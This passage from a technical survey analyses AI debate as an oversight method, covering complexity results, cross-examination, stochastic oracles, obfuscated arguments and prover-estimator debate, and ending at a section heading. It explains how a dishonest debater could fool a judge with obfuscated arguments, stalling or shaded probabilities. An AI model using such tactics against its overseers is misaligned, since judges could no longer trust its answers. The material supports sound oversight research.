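Chang and colleagues also show that the impossibility depends on the gap between 2/3 and 1/3. If the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, however small the difference, a single prover can handle all of PSPACE for every oracle. To check a computation of 2^40 steps, the verifier asks the prover for the machine's state at the halfway point, tosses a coin to choose one half, and repeats this on the chosen half. After 40 rounds a single step remains, which the verifier can check with at most one query. When a claim is wrong, at least one of its two halves is wrong, but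 the coin may choose the other. If only one step is wrong, the verifier catches the prover with probability 1 in 2^40, so it would have to run the protocol about a trillion times to catch the prover reliably.

*Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity* (Istrate, 2026), a preprint, shows that with probability 1 over a random oracle A, there is a coNP problem with infinitely many "yes" cases, no infinite subset of which has an interactive proof. Such a problem is called immune to IP. A verifier that keeps its chance of accepting any false claim low can therefore confirm only finitely many true ones, even if it is allowed to fail at some lengths and reject any number of true claims. Istrate's "rare-or-wrong" method shows that at each length, the verifier either seldom accepts or accepts so many true cases that it must also accept a good share of the false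 cases that look almost the same. A verifier that accepts at infinitely many lengths therefore makes infinitely many mistakes.

The theorems are a weaker reason for pessimism about human judges than "with probability 1" suggests, because that probability is over random oracles. A million answers from a random oracle give no information about the next one, but human judgments are more predictable. For example, a lawyer who rejects a vague delivery date in clause 2 of a contract will probably reject the same wording in clause 31. The theorems rule out a protocol that assumes nothing about the oracle, but not one that uses this kind of regularity.

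### Four hundred answers and ten queries

All these problems involve exponentially many strings, while the contract has only 400 passages. But the same argument shows that, in general, ten queries aren't enough to check the passages.

Suppose the lawyer would approve all 400 passages, and some protocol lets the model convince a verifier that makes ten queries. The verifier's chances of asking about each passage add up to at most ten, so at least one passage has a chance of at most 10/400, or 2.5%. Now suppose the lawyer would reject that passage and approve the rest. If the model acts as though the lawyer would still approve all 400, the verifier's chance of accepting drops by at most 2.5 percentage points. A protocol that always accepts flawless contracts therefore accepts this flawed one at least 97.5% of the time.

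Assuming that the cheating model has limited computing power, as cryptographic protocols do, doesn't help, because the model only has to run the honest strategy with one answer changed.

The verifier could also ask, for example, whether anything is wrong in passages 1 to 200. An arbitrary oracle's answer need not be related to its answers about single passages. A real lawyer's answer would be related, but she would have to read 200 passages to give it, so the question would take far more work than a usual query.

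Chen and colleagues argue that, with a random oracle, the verifier has to check every call if the output depends on every one of many answers being right. For example, suppose the computation asks the oracle 400 fixed questions and outputs whether the number of 1s is even (the parity). A cheating prover can flip one of the 400 answers at random in its own copy of the oracle and otherwise follow the honest strategy. The altered oracle is exactly as random as the real one, so the prover's messages don't reveal which answer it flipped. A verifier with ten queries finds the flipped answer with probability at most 2.5%. To accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, the usual thresholds, the verifier would need to make at least a third of the 400 queries.

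Neither argument applies if changing a few answers doesn't change the output. For example, a developer who only needs to know whether the lawyer would approve most of the passages, and knows the result isn't close, can ask the lawyer about a few chosen at random.

### Proofs that a verifier reads in only a few places

For ordinary computations, the most striking savings come from probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written in a format that lets a verifier check them by reading a few randomly chosen places. In 1992, Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy proved that every NP claim has such a proof, and that the verifier needs to read only a constant number of bits, however long the proof is.

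Fortnow constructed an oracle A for which no fixed polynomial number of proof bits is enough for a verifier to check all NP problems. If the verifier may read n^k bits of the proof, the hard claim is that A contains a string of length n^(2k). For k = 1 and n = 20, the string has 400 bits and the verifier may read 20 bits of the proof. Once the verifier has tossed its coins, those 20 bits can take about a million values. If each value leads to at most a million oracle queries, the verifier can query only about a trillion strings, out of roughly 10^120. A randomly chosen string x is almost certainly not among them. So if a proof convinces the verifier when x is the only string of that length in A, the same proof still convinces it after x is removed and the claim becomes false.

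Anyone who reads the whole name of x can check the claim with one query. But a verifier that reads only 20 bits of the proof can't learn from it where to query.

In 2020, Chiesa and Liu established further limits for computations with oracles, as Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) report in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*. Their results cover probabilistically checkable proofs and interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover sends several long messages and the verifier reads a few bits of each. Most practical proof systems start from an interactive oracle proof, according to Guan and colleagues, so the limits affect the usual way of building these systems. The limits leave open whether someone could build a succinct argument differently.

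### The all-zero row

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan closed this gap in 2025 by proving that, with a random oracle, no succinct argument covers all oracle-aided computations. According to Chiesa and colleagues, the result holds even if the prover and verifier may interact, and even if soundness only has to hold against cheating provers with limited computing power.

Their hard problem uses a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row has an m-bit label w, and the entry in column i is the first bit of the oracle's answer to the query (w, i). The claim is that some row consists entirely of zeros, and the label of such a row is the witness. In symbols,

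C^O(w) = 1 exactly when the first bit of O(w, i) is 0 for every i from 1 to m.

Chiesa and colleagues use the same table for a result about hiding private data. They compare the rows to candidate molecules and the columns to laboratory tests. A zero means the molecule passed the test, and the claim is that some molecule passed every test.

This is the same arrangement as the blocks of strings in the random-oracle proof for coNP, with zeros instead of ones. A table again has one all-zero row on average, and about 37% of tables have none. But the claim is now that such a row exists, rather than that none does. A verifier given the row's label can confirm the claim with m queries. For ordinary NP claims, some cryptographic arguments send the verifier far less data than the witness contains, and the question is whether the same is possible here.

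Chiesa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cheating prover. When the table has no all-zero row, this prover picks a random label w and runs the honest prover's program with w as the witness. Whenever the program queries an entry in row w, the cheating prover replaces the first bit of the answer with 0. The program therefore behaves exactly as it would with an oracle whose row w was all zeros, and the verifier has to accept for that oracle. Because the verifier queries the original oracle, it can detect the difference, but only by querying row w. The cheating prover is efficient if the honest prover is.

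To query row w, the verifier needs its label, and a count like the one for written proofs shows that short messages can't convey it. Suppose m = 1000, the prover sends 900 bits in total, and the verifier makes a million queries. Once the verifier's coin tosses are fixed, there are 2^900 possible sequences of prover messages, each leading to at most a million queries. The verifier could therefore reach at most a million times 2^900 of the 2^1000 rows. The cheater chose w at random, so the chance that row w is among them is less than 1 in 10^24. If the verifier never queries row w, it accepts the false claim just as it would accept a true one. To prevent this, the prover has to send nearly as many bits as the witness contains, and the verifier needs time to read them.

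The number of queries the verifier needs depends on the prover's computing power. Suppose the prover sends the whole label and the verifier checks ten random columns. To cheat, the prover needs a row that is almost all zeros. A prover with limited computing power can only find one by searching, and even the best of a trillion rows would contain nearly 400 ones among its 1000 entries, so ten checks would expose it about 99% of the time. But the table contains about 1000 rows with only one nonzero entry. A prover with unlimited power could name one of these, and ten checks would find that entry only 1% of the time.

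## Two opposing provers and why debate works with any oracle

A single prover can't establish that no 40-bit string belongs to A, because the verifier doesn't know which of the 1.1 trillion strings to check. A second prover who wants the opposite verdict can tell it. The judge asks this opponent to name a 40-bit string in A and queries the oracle on it. The opponent wins if the oracle returns 1, which shows the claim is false, and loses if it returns 0. An honest opponent therefore wins whenever A contains a 40-bit string, and no opponent can win if A contains none. The judge makes one query, while a verifier with a single prover would need about 370 billion.

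The impossibility proof for single provers does not work for debate. It requires the verifier to receive the same messages after we add a rarely queried string z to A, but in a debate the honest opponent now sends z.

Checking a contract with 400 passages also takes only one query. One model claims the lawyer would approve every passage, a second model names a passage it predicts she would reject, and the lawyer reads that passage.

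### From one objection to PSPACE

Many claims can't be settled by a single objection, because the objection may itself be flawed. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice proposes a holiday in Alaska, and Bob answers that Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this line of argument without having to compare everything about Alaska and Bali.

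Alice wins if there is a statement x1 such that for every reply x2 there is a further statement x3, and so on, with the judge's check H(x1, x2, x3, ...) equal to 1. The same alternation of "there is" and "for every" describes a winning position in a game. With a fixed number of turns, debate covers one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. Li and colleagues trace the idea to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

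The proof is easiest to follow for a machine M that has polynomial memory and an oracle O. M may run for exponentially many steps. A snapshot of M records everything in its memory at one moment, including any query it is writing. Alice claims that M^O, starting from the input, reaches a certain accepting snapshot after T steps. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice states the snapshot halfway through the disputed stretch.
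2. Bob picks the half that he says is wrong.
3. They repeat this on the chosen half until only one step is left.
4. The judge checks this step. If it is an oracle call, the judge makes the same query.

If Alice's claim is true, she can state the true snapshots and win whichever halves Bob picks. If it is false, at least one half is false, whatever snapshot she makes up. An honest Bob picks a false half every time, so Alice ends up defending a false claim about a single step. Halving 2^1000 steps down to one takes 1,000 rounds, so the judge needs only polynomial time.

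Conversely, a program with polynomial memory can go through all possible debates one at a time, querying O whenever the judge would, and work out who wins if both provers play optimally. So DEBATE and PSPACE are equal for every oracle.

In the single-prover version of this halving, the verifier chose a half by coin flip and almost always missed a lone wrong step. Here Bob chooses, and he finds the step every time because he knows which half is wrong.

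Halving also works for counting. There are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice says there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob picks the second range, which contains only 11 and 13. Alice has to divide her three primes between 8–11 and 12–15, and claims two and one. Bob picks 8–11, then 8–9, and Alice is left claiming that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and run one primality test.

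If we replace "is this number prime?" with "does this string belong to A?", the debaters can also settle whether A contains an odd number of 40-bit strings, using 40 rounds and one query. No single-prover protocol can do this reliably for a random oracle.

The proof works for every oracle because the judge queries O only at inputs that M would query, such as the text of a passage, and never at points like (3, 10) from the sumcheck example.

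### Debaters that run in polynomial time

If M runs for 2^1000 steps, neither debater can simulate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore consider computations whose number of steps T is polynomial for doubly efficient debate. The honest debater must win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge should ideally make the same number of oracle queries however long the computation is.

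Suppose the contract check takes 1,024 steps, counting each call to the lawyer as one step, and step 700 is a call about passage 273. The lawyer would reject this passage. Alice wants the contract accepted, so in her version of the run she gives the answer at step 700 as 1 and continues as if the lawyer had approved.

| Round | Steps in dispute | Alice states the snapshot after step | Is it correct? | Bob picks |
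|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | yes | second half |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 768 | no | first half |
| 3 | 513–768 | 640 | yes | second half |
| 4 | 641–768 | 704 | no | first half |
| 5 | 641–704 | 672 | yes | second half |
| 6 | 673–704 | 688 | yes | second half |
| 7 | 689–704 | 696 | yes | second half |
| 8 | 697–704 | 700 | no | first half |
| 9 | 697–700 | 698 | yes | second half |
| 10 | 699–700 | 699 | yes | second half |

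Only step 700 is left. The judge shows passage 273 to the lawyer, who rejects it, and Alice loses. If she had lied about other snapshots instead, Bob would have led the judge to an error at a different step.

An honest Alice runs M once, and an honest Bob does about the same amount of work. But the judge has to read ten snapshots. If M keeps 50,000 characters of notes on how the lawyer interprets the contract's terms, that is half a million characters. A program could read them, but the amount to read grows with M's memory.

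### Cross-examination

Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020, avoids this drawback. The judge and the debaters may question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate with one another. The judge may also read only selected parts of the debate. For a language model, a copy can be the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context.

In the protocol, Alice writes out the whole run, Bob gives the number of a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. In the example, Bob says "700". The judge reads the query and answer that Alice recorded at that step, and puts the same query to the lawyer.

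This only works if Alice can't change her record after hearing Bob's objection. Otherwise she could claim that step 700 was about a different passage that the lawyer would approve. A stored transcript prevents this. If the record is too long to store, the judge can ask a copy of Alice what the record contains at step 700. The copy doesn't know what Bob objected to or what the original Alice said, so it can't adjust its answer to help her.

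Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that cross-examination also extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP when the debaters have unlimited computing power. With some oracles, cooperating provers can't handle all of NEXP.

### When the oracle's answers vary

Both protocols assume that the lawyer always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose she approves each of the 400 passages with probability 90%. The chance that she approves all of them is about 5 in 10^19. But Alice can write out a run with 400 approvals, and Bob can't call any single entry wrong, because each approval was likely.

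Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by making Alice commit to probabilities:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability p that the next bit of the run is 1.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks that p is wrong. The judge then puts the disputed question to the oracle many times, and Alice wins if the share of 1s is close enough to p.
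4. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit of the run decides the outcome.

Suppose p is 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.71. They add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.33. This is less than p, so the bit is 1. As long as one debater picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result.

Alice can still shade each probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over many steps these small errors may add up. The theorem therefore limits how strongly the result can depend on the oracle's probabilities. M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every input x and every other oracle O′,

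|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of answering 1 to the same query. If K is 5, changing the oracle's probabilities by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final result by less than five points.

The contract check has a very large K. If the lawyer approves each passage with probability 100%, the contract always passes, but at 99.9% it passes only 67% of the time. A 0.1-point drop in her approval rate lowers the pass rate by 33 points, so K is at least 330. If the question is instead whether she approves most passages, and she approves each one with probability 90%, K is only about 2, because her approval rates would have to fall by about 40 points to change the result.

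The number of queries grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The published protocol also has large constant factors. The judge would have to ask about 20 million questions even for K = 1, because it estimates Alice's probability to within about 1 in 600. A more careful choice of constants would reduce this number, but distinguishing two probabilities that differ by a small δ generally takes on the order of 1/δ² samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized the theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

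Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice follows a written plan, which includes leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Suppose she excludes one and says a rater would find it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them say it is.

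### Claims that come with a witness

The researcher may have no plan and only ask whether caffeine improves learning. In the version with a witness, Alice first produces the plan and a justification for it. The debaters then argue over whether the plan is sound and whether she carried it out correctly. The theorem assumes the honest debater starts with a correct witness, so it doesn't cover the work of finding one. It also applies only to answers that people could have checked by going through the whole argument.

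The table gives the costs up to constant factors, where S is M's memory and l is the length of a query.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic oracle, halving | T log T | S log T | constant | always |
| Deterministic oracle, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant | always |
| Stochastic oracle, K-Lipschitz, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² | with probability at least 3/5 |
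| Witness, deterministic oracle, cross-examination | T | l log T | constant | always |
| Witness, stochastic oracle, K-Lipschitz, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² | with probability at least 3/5 |

The fourth row has T instead of T log T because Brown-Cohen and colleagues state it that way, but the debaters run the same protocol as in the second row. In the two stochastic settings, repeating the debate raises the probability above 3/5.

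### Refereed games and cloud computing

Before debate was proposed as a way to supervise AI, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced refereed games, in which a verifier exchanges private messages with two opposing provers. According to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014), Feige and Kilian later proved that refereed games with one round of messages decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, they decide exactly the problems in EXP, which are those solvable in exponential time.

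But Feige and Kilian's protocol for EXP uses arithmetization, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* points out. *Class Description*, an online catalogue of complexity classes, lists the equality with EXP only for the case without an oracle. Two opposing provers are therefore not enough to make a theorem relativize. The protocol also has to avoid evaluating the oracle at points where the oracle is undefined.

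*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) also uses competing provers, in this case to check cloud computing. A client gives the same computation to several servers and finds the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. If two servers disagree, the client narrows down the dispute in a number of rounds that grows with log T. A hash function shortens the data the servers send, so the client doesn't need to read whole snapshots of the computation, but it also makes the guarantee computational. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

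*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, adds a single-round protocol with a statistical guarantee. It works for certain circuits with few layers but again relies on arithmetization. Kol and Raz also reduce the number of rounds, but their judge needs the low-degree extension of the input at a random point, which in the contract example would again require all 400 of the lawyer's answers.

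In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), the oracle is an expensive experiment. Suppose a biologist wants to know which of two AI models better predicts how proteins interact, and checking one prediction requires making and imaging the proteins. Two competing provers report the experimental results for a sample of proteins. If their reports differ, the biologist does one of the disputed experiments herself and then relies on the prover who was right about it. When inputs are uniformly distributed and error is the share of wrong predictions, the protocol needs only one query to the ground truth to pick, with high probability, a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. With one prover, the biologist would have to check almost every possible input. However, the provers may need exponential time, and Canetti and colleagues show that a general-purpose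 protocol can't avoid this.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the input and the debate that a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the debate can be as long as they like.

For a circuit with 1,024 gates, the judge needs to read only 13 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 10 bits, then the values of that gate and its two inputs. In general, a circuit with s gates needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

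The same method works on the judge's own calculations. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string for each input length.

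A judge can't do much better than this. A judge that reads b bits, using each one to decide where to look next, can reach fewer than 2^b different places. To evaluate a function that depends on all n of its input bits, the judge must therefore read at least log n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge toss coins reduces this by at most about three bits.

The upper bound on how many bits the judge must read depends on the size of the circuit that carries out the judge's check. For a circuit with a trillion gates, it is only 43 bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, which is too optimistic as a general figure because it ignores circuit size. Each query reads one bit, so it doesn't correspond to a question for a lawyer, who has to read a whole passage to answer even one question,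 and a passage can contain thousands of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how human judgments affect the number of queries, and whether it stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited computing power.

### What the honest debater has to do

All these protocols assume that the debater on the correct side plays honestly. If Bob misses the error at step 700 or keeps quiet about it, the judge accepts a flawed contract.

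Bob also has to be able to find the error, which requires him to predict the lawyer's answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much ability in AI systems, and they ask whether approximately correct predictions would be enough. Such predictions are not always enough in their present protocol for a deterministic oracle. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that the lawyer would approve most of the 400 passages, and predicts each answer with 99% accuracy. Her record will contain about four mistakes, and Bob wins if he points to any of them, even though her claim is true. Some arguments also contain errors that neither debater can find in a reasonable time.

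Defenders of debate argue that its rules reward honesty, so they don't need to assume that the debaters have good character. One debater's win is the other's loss, and the debater with the correct answer has a feasible strategy that wins more often than not. Training through self-play should therefore favour this strategy. Canetti and colleagues add that protocols of this kind often seem to keep their guarantees when both provers pursue opposing interests. As evidence, they point to commercial systems in which telling the truth is profitable. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) replaces the honest server with servers that act to maximize their pay.

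Such incentives only work for improvements the judge can measure. Canetti and colleagues give the example of a judge that can't detect differences in error smaller than some threshold. A prover whose error is already at the threshold has no reason to improve further. Irving and colleagues also warn that in training, debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to dishonest opponents.

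The assumption matters even more after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without a human at that stage and trusting Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Nobody then checks whether the answer is right when Bob stays silent. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, Bob may well overlook the same errors as Alice.

Critics also doubt that human judges would behave like the judge in the theorems. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes judges who side with whoever spoke last, and debates that need as many rounds as there are relevant facts. A dishonest debater can then stall until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression. Stalling doesn't work in doubly efficient debate because the protocol limits the number of rounds and the judge checks only one step. But both sides must agree beforehand on a procedure M whose steps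 a person can check one at a time, and an open-ended argument between two AI models has no such procedure.

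## Debaters with limited computing power, and arguments that small errors can overturn

In doubly efficient debate, the honest debater writes out a whole argument in steps that a person could check. Many arguments are too long to write out this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI model's computation can be short even when a version of it that a person could follow is too long for the model to produce. For example, a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

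In recursive debate, the debaters write out only part of the full argument. Alice splits her claim into a few sub-claims and answers each. Bob picks one whose answer he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that one, and they continue until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. With ten sub-claims per split and six rounds, the full tree ends in a million simple claims, but the debaters write down only 60 sub-claims.

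For this to work, Bob has to pick a wrong answer in every round. In the halving protocol he could do this because he had run the computation himself. Here the tree is too large for him to explore, so he needs another way to tell which branch contains the error.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people in all the roles. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers noticed several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. Cross-examination, for example, keeps a debater from making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant. But they found no rule that stops obfuscated arguments.

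An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but when Bob has to locate the error, he can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes, is a simple example. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She picks a number X and splits her claim into "there is no factor below X" and "there is no factor above X". Bob knows at least one of these is false. If he could reliably tell which one at every split, he could factor the number.

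Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false statement F. Alice picks three statements A, B and C, each of which is as likely to be true as false as far as anyone can tell. She then claims:

1. If B, then A.
2. If statement 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then (if A, then F).
4. If statement 3 is true, then (if A, then F).

Statements 1 and 2 together prove A, statements 3 and 4 prove "if A, then F", and so all four prove F. In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. Exactly one of the four is therefore false, and which one depends on A, B and C. For example, if A is false and B is true, statement 1 is false. Alice can split each statement again in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, and one of them is false.

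Alice picks a related claim that would support her answer and has about an even chance of being true even if her answer is wrong. After many such steps, she is either defending a true claim or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Two honest arguments from the experiments each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can also claim that a correct argument must contain a wrong step, without saying which one.

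The RSA example probably wouldn't fool a judge, since Bob can explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves nothing. The physics arguments are more troubling because an expert may distrust an argument after seeing similar approaches fail, but be unable to turn that experience into reasons a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano report that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that people can produce such arguments in natural debates, but they don't measure how often the arguments would defeat a skilled opponent.

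Cross-examination had extended debate to NEXP for debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters that run in polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can only trust answers to problems in MA, where a prover writes out a proof of polynomial length and a randomized program checks it. In practice, they would trust an argument only if picking branches at random would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs before developers can rely on it to train AI systems.

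### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims into sub-claims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The parties agree in advance on a rule, such as "all of them" or "most of them", for combining the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim.

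1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the sub-claims, which states how likely each combination of true and false is.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination from this distribution, and the rule turns it into a bit b, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
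5. If p was Bob's probability for the current claim, Alice receives s · c · (b − p). Here s is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The factor c sets the size of the stakes. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
6. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it carries over from his distribution.
7. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the last claim, and that judgment takes the place of b.

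Alice can also earn a small reward at the start. A random draw picks "true" or "false" according to Bob's first probability, and she earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the result matches her answer. The stakes then grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the starting reward is 1/256, and the later stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob replies that exactly one range does, and that each is equally likely. Every combination in his distribution makes Alice's original claim false. This matches the probability of 0 he gave earlier to the number being prime, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison.

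She then picks a range that Bob thinks has a 90% chance of containing no factor. If she says "too low" and a judge could settle the matter at once, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, so she would average zero. She would have to know something about where the factor is to do better, and Bob has defended himself without knowing where it is.

### Why the argument has to be stable

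An honest Alice can still lose if small errors can overturn her argument. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and Alice claims that most of them do. Bob dishonestly puts the probability of her claim at 20%, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob describes the studies truthfully, the random draw gives b = 1 and Alice earns 0.8 times the stakes.

To avoid this loss, Bob's new distribution has to make the majority fail 80% of the time. Each failure requires at least 17 of the 66 supporting studies to be wrong. An average of at least 13.6 studies are therefore wrong in his distribution, so he must give at least one of them about a 21% or higher chance of being wrong. Alice picks that study. Bob's error is now about a quarter as large, but the stakes are four times higher, so he doesn't avoid the loss.

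If Alice claimed instead that all of 99 statements are true, Bob could make her claim fail 80% of the time by making one randomly chosen statement wrong in those cases. His probability for each statement would be off by less than one percentage point. If the stakes still grew by a factor of four, Alice could recover almost nothing in the next round.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore call a decomposition ρ-stable at a claim if randomly altering the correct answers to its sub-claims, with each answer changing with probability at most ε, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and every such way of altering the answers, including correlated changes, as when exactly one of the 99 statements is wrong. For the 66 studies ρ is just under 4, and for the 99 statements it is 99.

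The main theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her decompositions are ρ-stable, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward over all questions to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions that she answers correctly and η is a small allowance.

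With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is always right can earn 1/256 per question, while one who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/256 plus the allowance. The upper bound doesn't require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she may fail to establish it, but she can't use unstable arguments to profit from false claims.

### What it takes to be Bob

The soundness proof constructs Bob from Alice's strategy. It starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. If some test built from Alice's strategy distinguishes the estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates in the direction the test reveals. The number of corrections is limited, and once no such test works, Alice can't reliably say in which direction Bob is wrong.

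Nobody can run this construction, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, with size at most of order q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η². Here q is the number of sub-claims, n is the length of a claim, and each unit of size may include one call to Alice. The number of sub-claims has to be small, because 2^(3q) is about a billion for ten sub-claims and has 90 digits for 99 studies.

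Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice as the leader and Bob as the follower. Alice commits to a strategy, and Bob sees it and replies as well as possible. Alice chooses the strategy that does best against such replies. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

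They prove that in every such equilibrium, up to small errors, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The conditions are strict. For ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and d = 3, guaranteeing more than 95% correct answers requires stable, answerable decompositions for about 99.996% of questions. One reason is that Alice's guaranteed reward is only 1/256 per question, while she may lose far more on a question that she can't handle. The allowance η must also be 1/25,600, which introduces a factor of about 655 million into the bound on Bob's size.

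This average-case guarantee limits how often Alice is wrong over a distribution of questions, but doesn't ensure that she is right about any particular one. That may be enough for training, where the developer wants rewards that favour honesty overall. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to sign a specific contract.

The first version of the theorem, from 2025, was wrong. It defined stability using the conditional probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others. Chen, Li and Xun, now co-authors, found the error and repaired the proof by using the unconditional probability of each sub-claim instead.

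Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with the 2025 protocol. Two copies of a language model with about one billion parameters debated questions about passages several thousand words long, and larger models played the human judge. The training didn't produce truthful debaters. Alice and Bob either settled into uninformative play or learned strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimates. Guan and Hou argue that small scale isn't the only cause, and that gradient-based training doesn't reliably find the equilibrium in the theorem. But their experiment is weak evidence about larger models. Even before training, Bob sometimes failed to state a valid probability. They also trained him to match the judge's verdicts, whereas in the theorem he maximizes his payoff in the game.

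Barnes raised a more basic objection in a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the original version. She praised the technical work but doubted that it solves her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both avoids false conclusions but also loses true ones. The protocol is not useful for arguments in which every step has to be right.

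How much this matters depends on how often people can find stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that, under their earlier definition, stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, because a majority vote over them tolerates some errors. But a judge has to know that the evidence is independent, since three studies that rely on the same flawed dataset may all be wrong.

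Irving added that Alice must also know the answers to her sub-claims. Otherwise she could rewrite the claim as a polynomial over a finite field. The polynomial's many values would in principle provide plenty of evidence, even though she couldn't compute them. He said the protocol also assumes two similar models. A much stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

### How easily a conclusion flips

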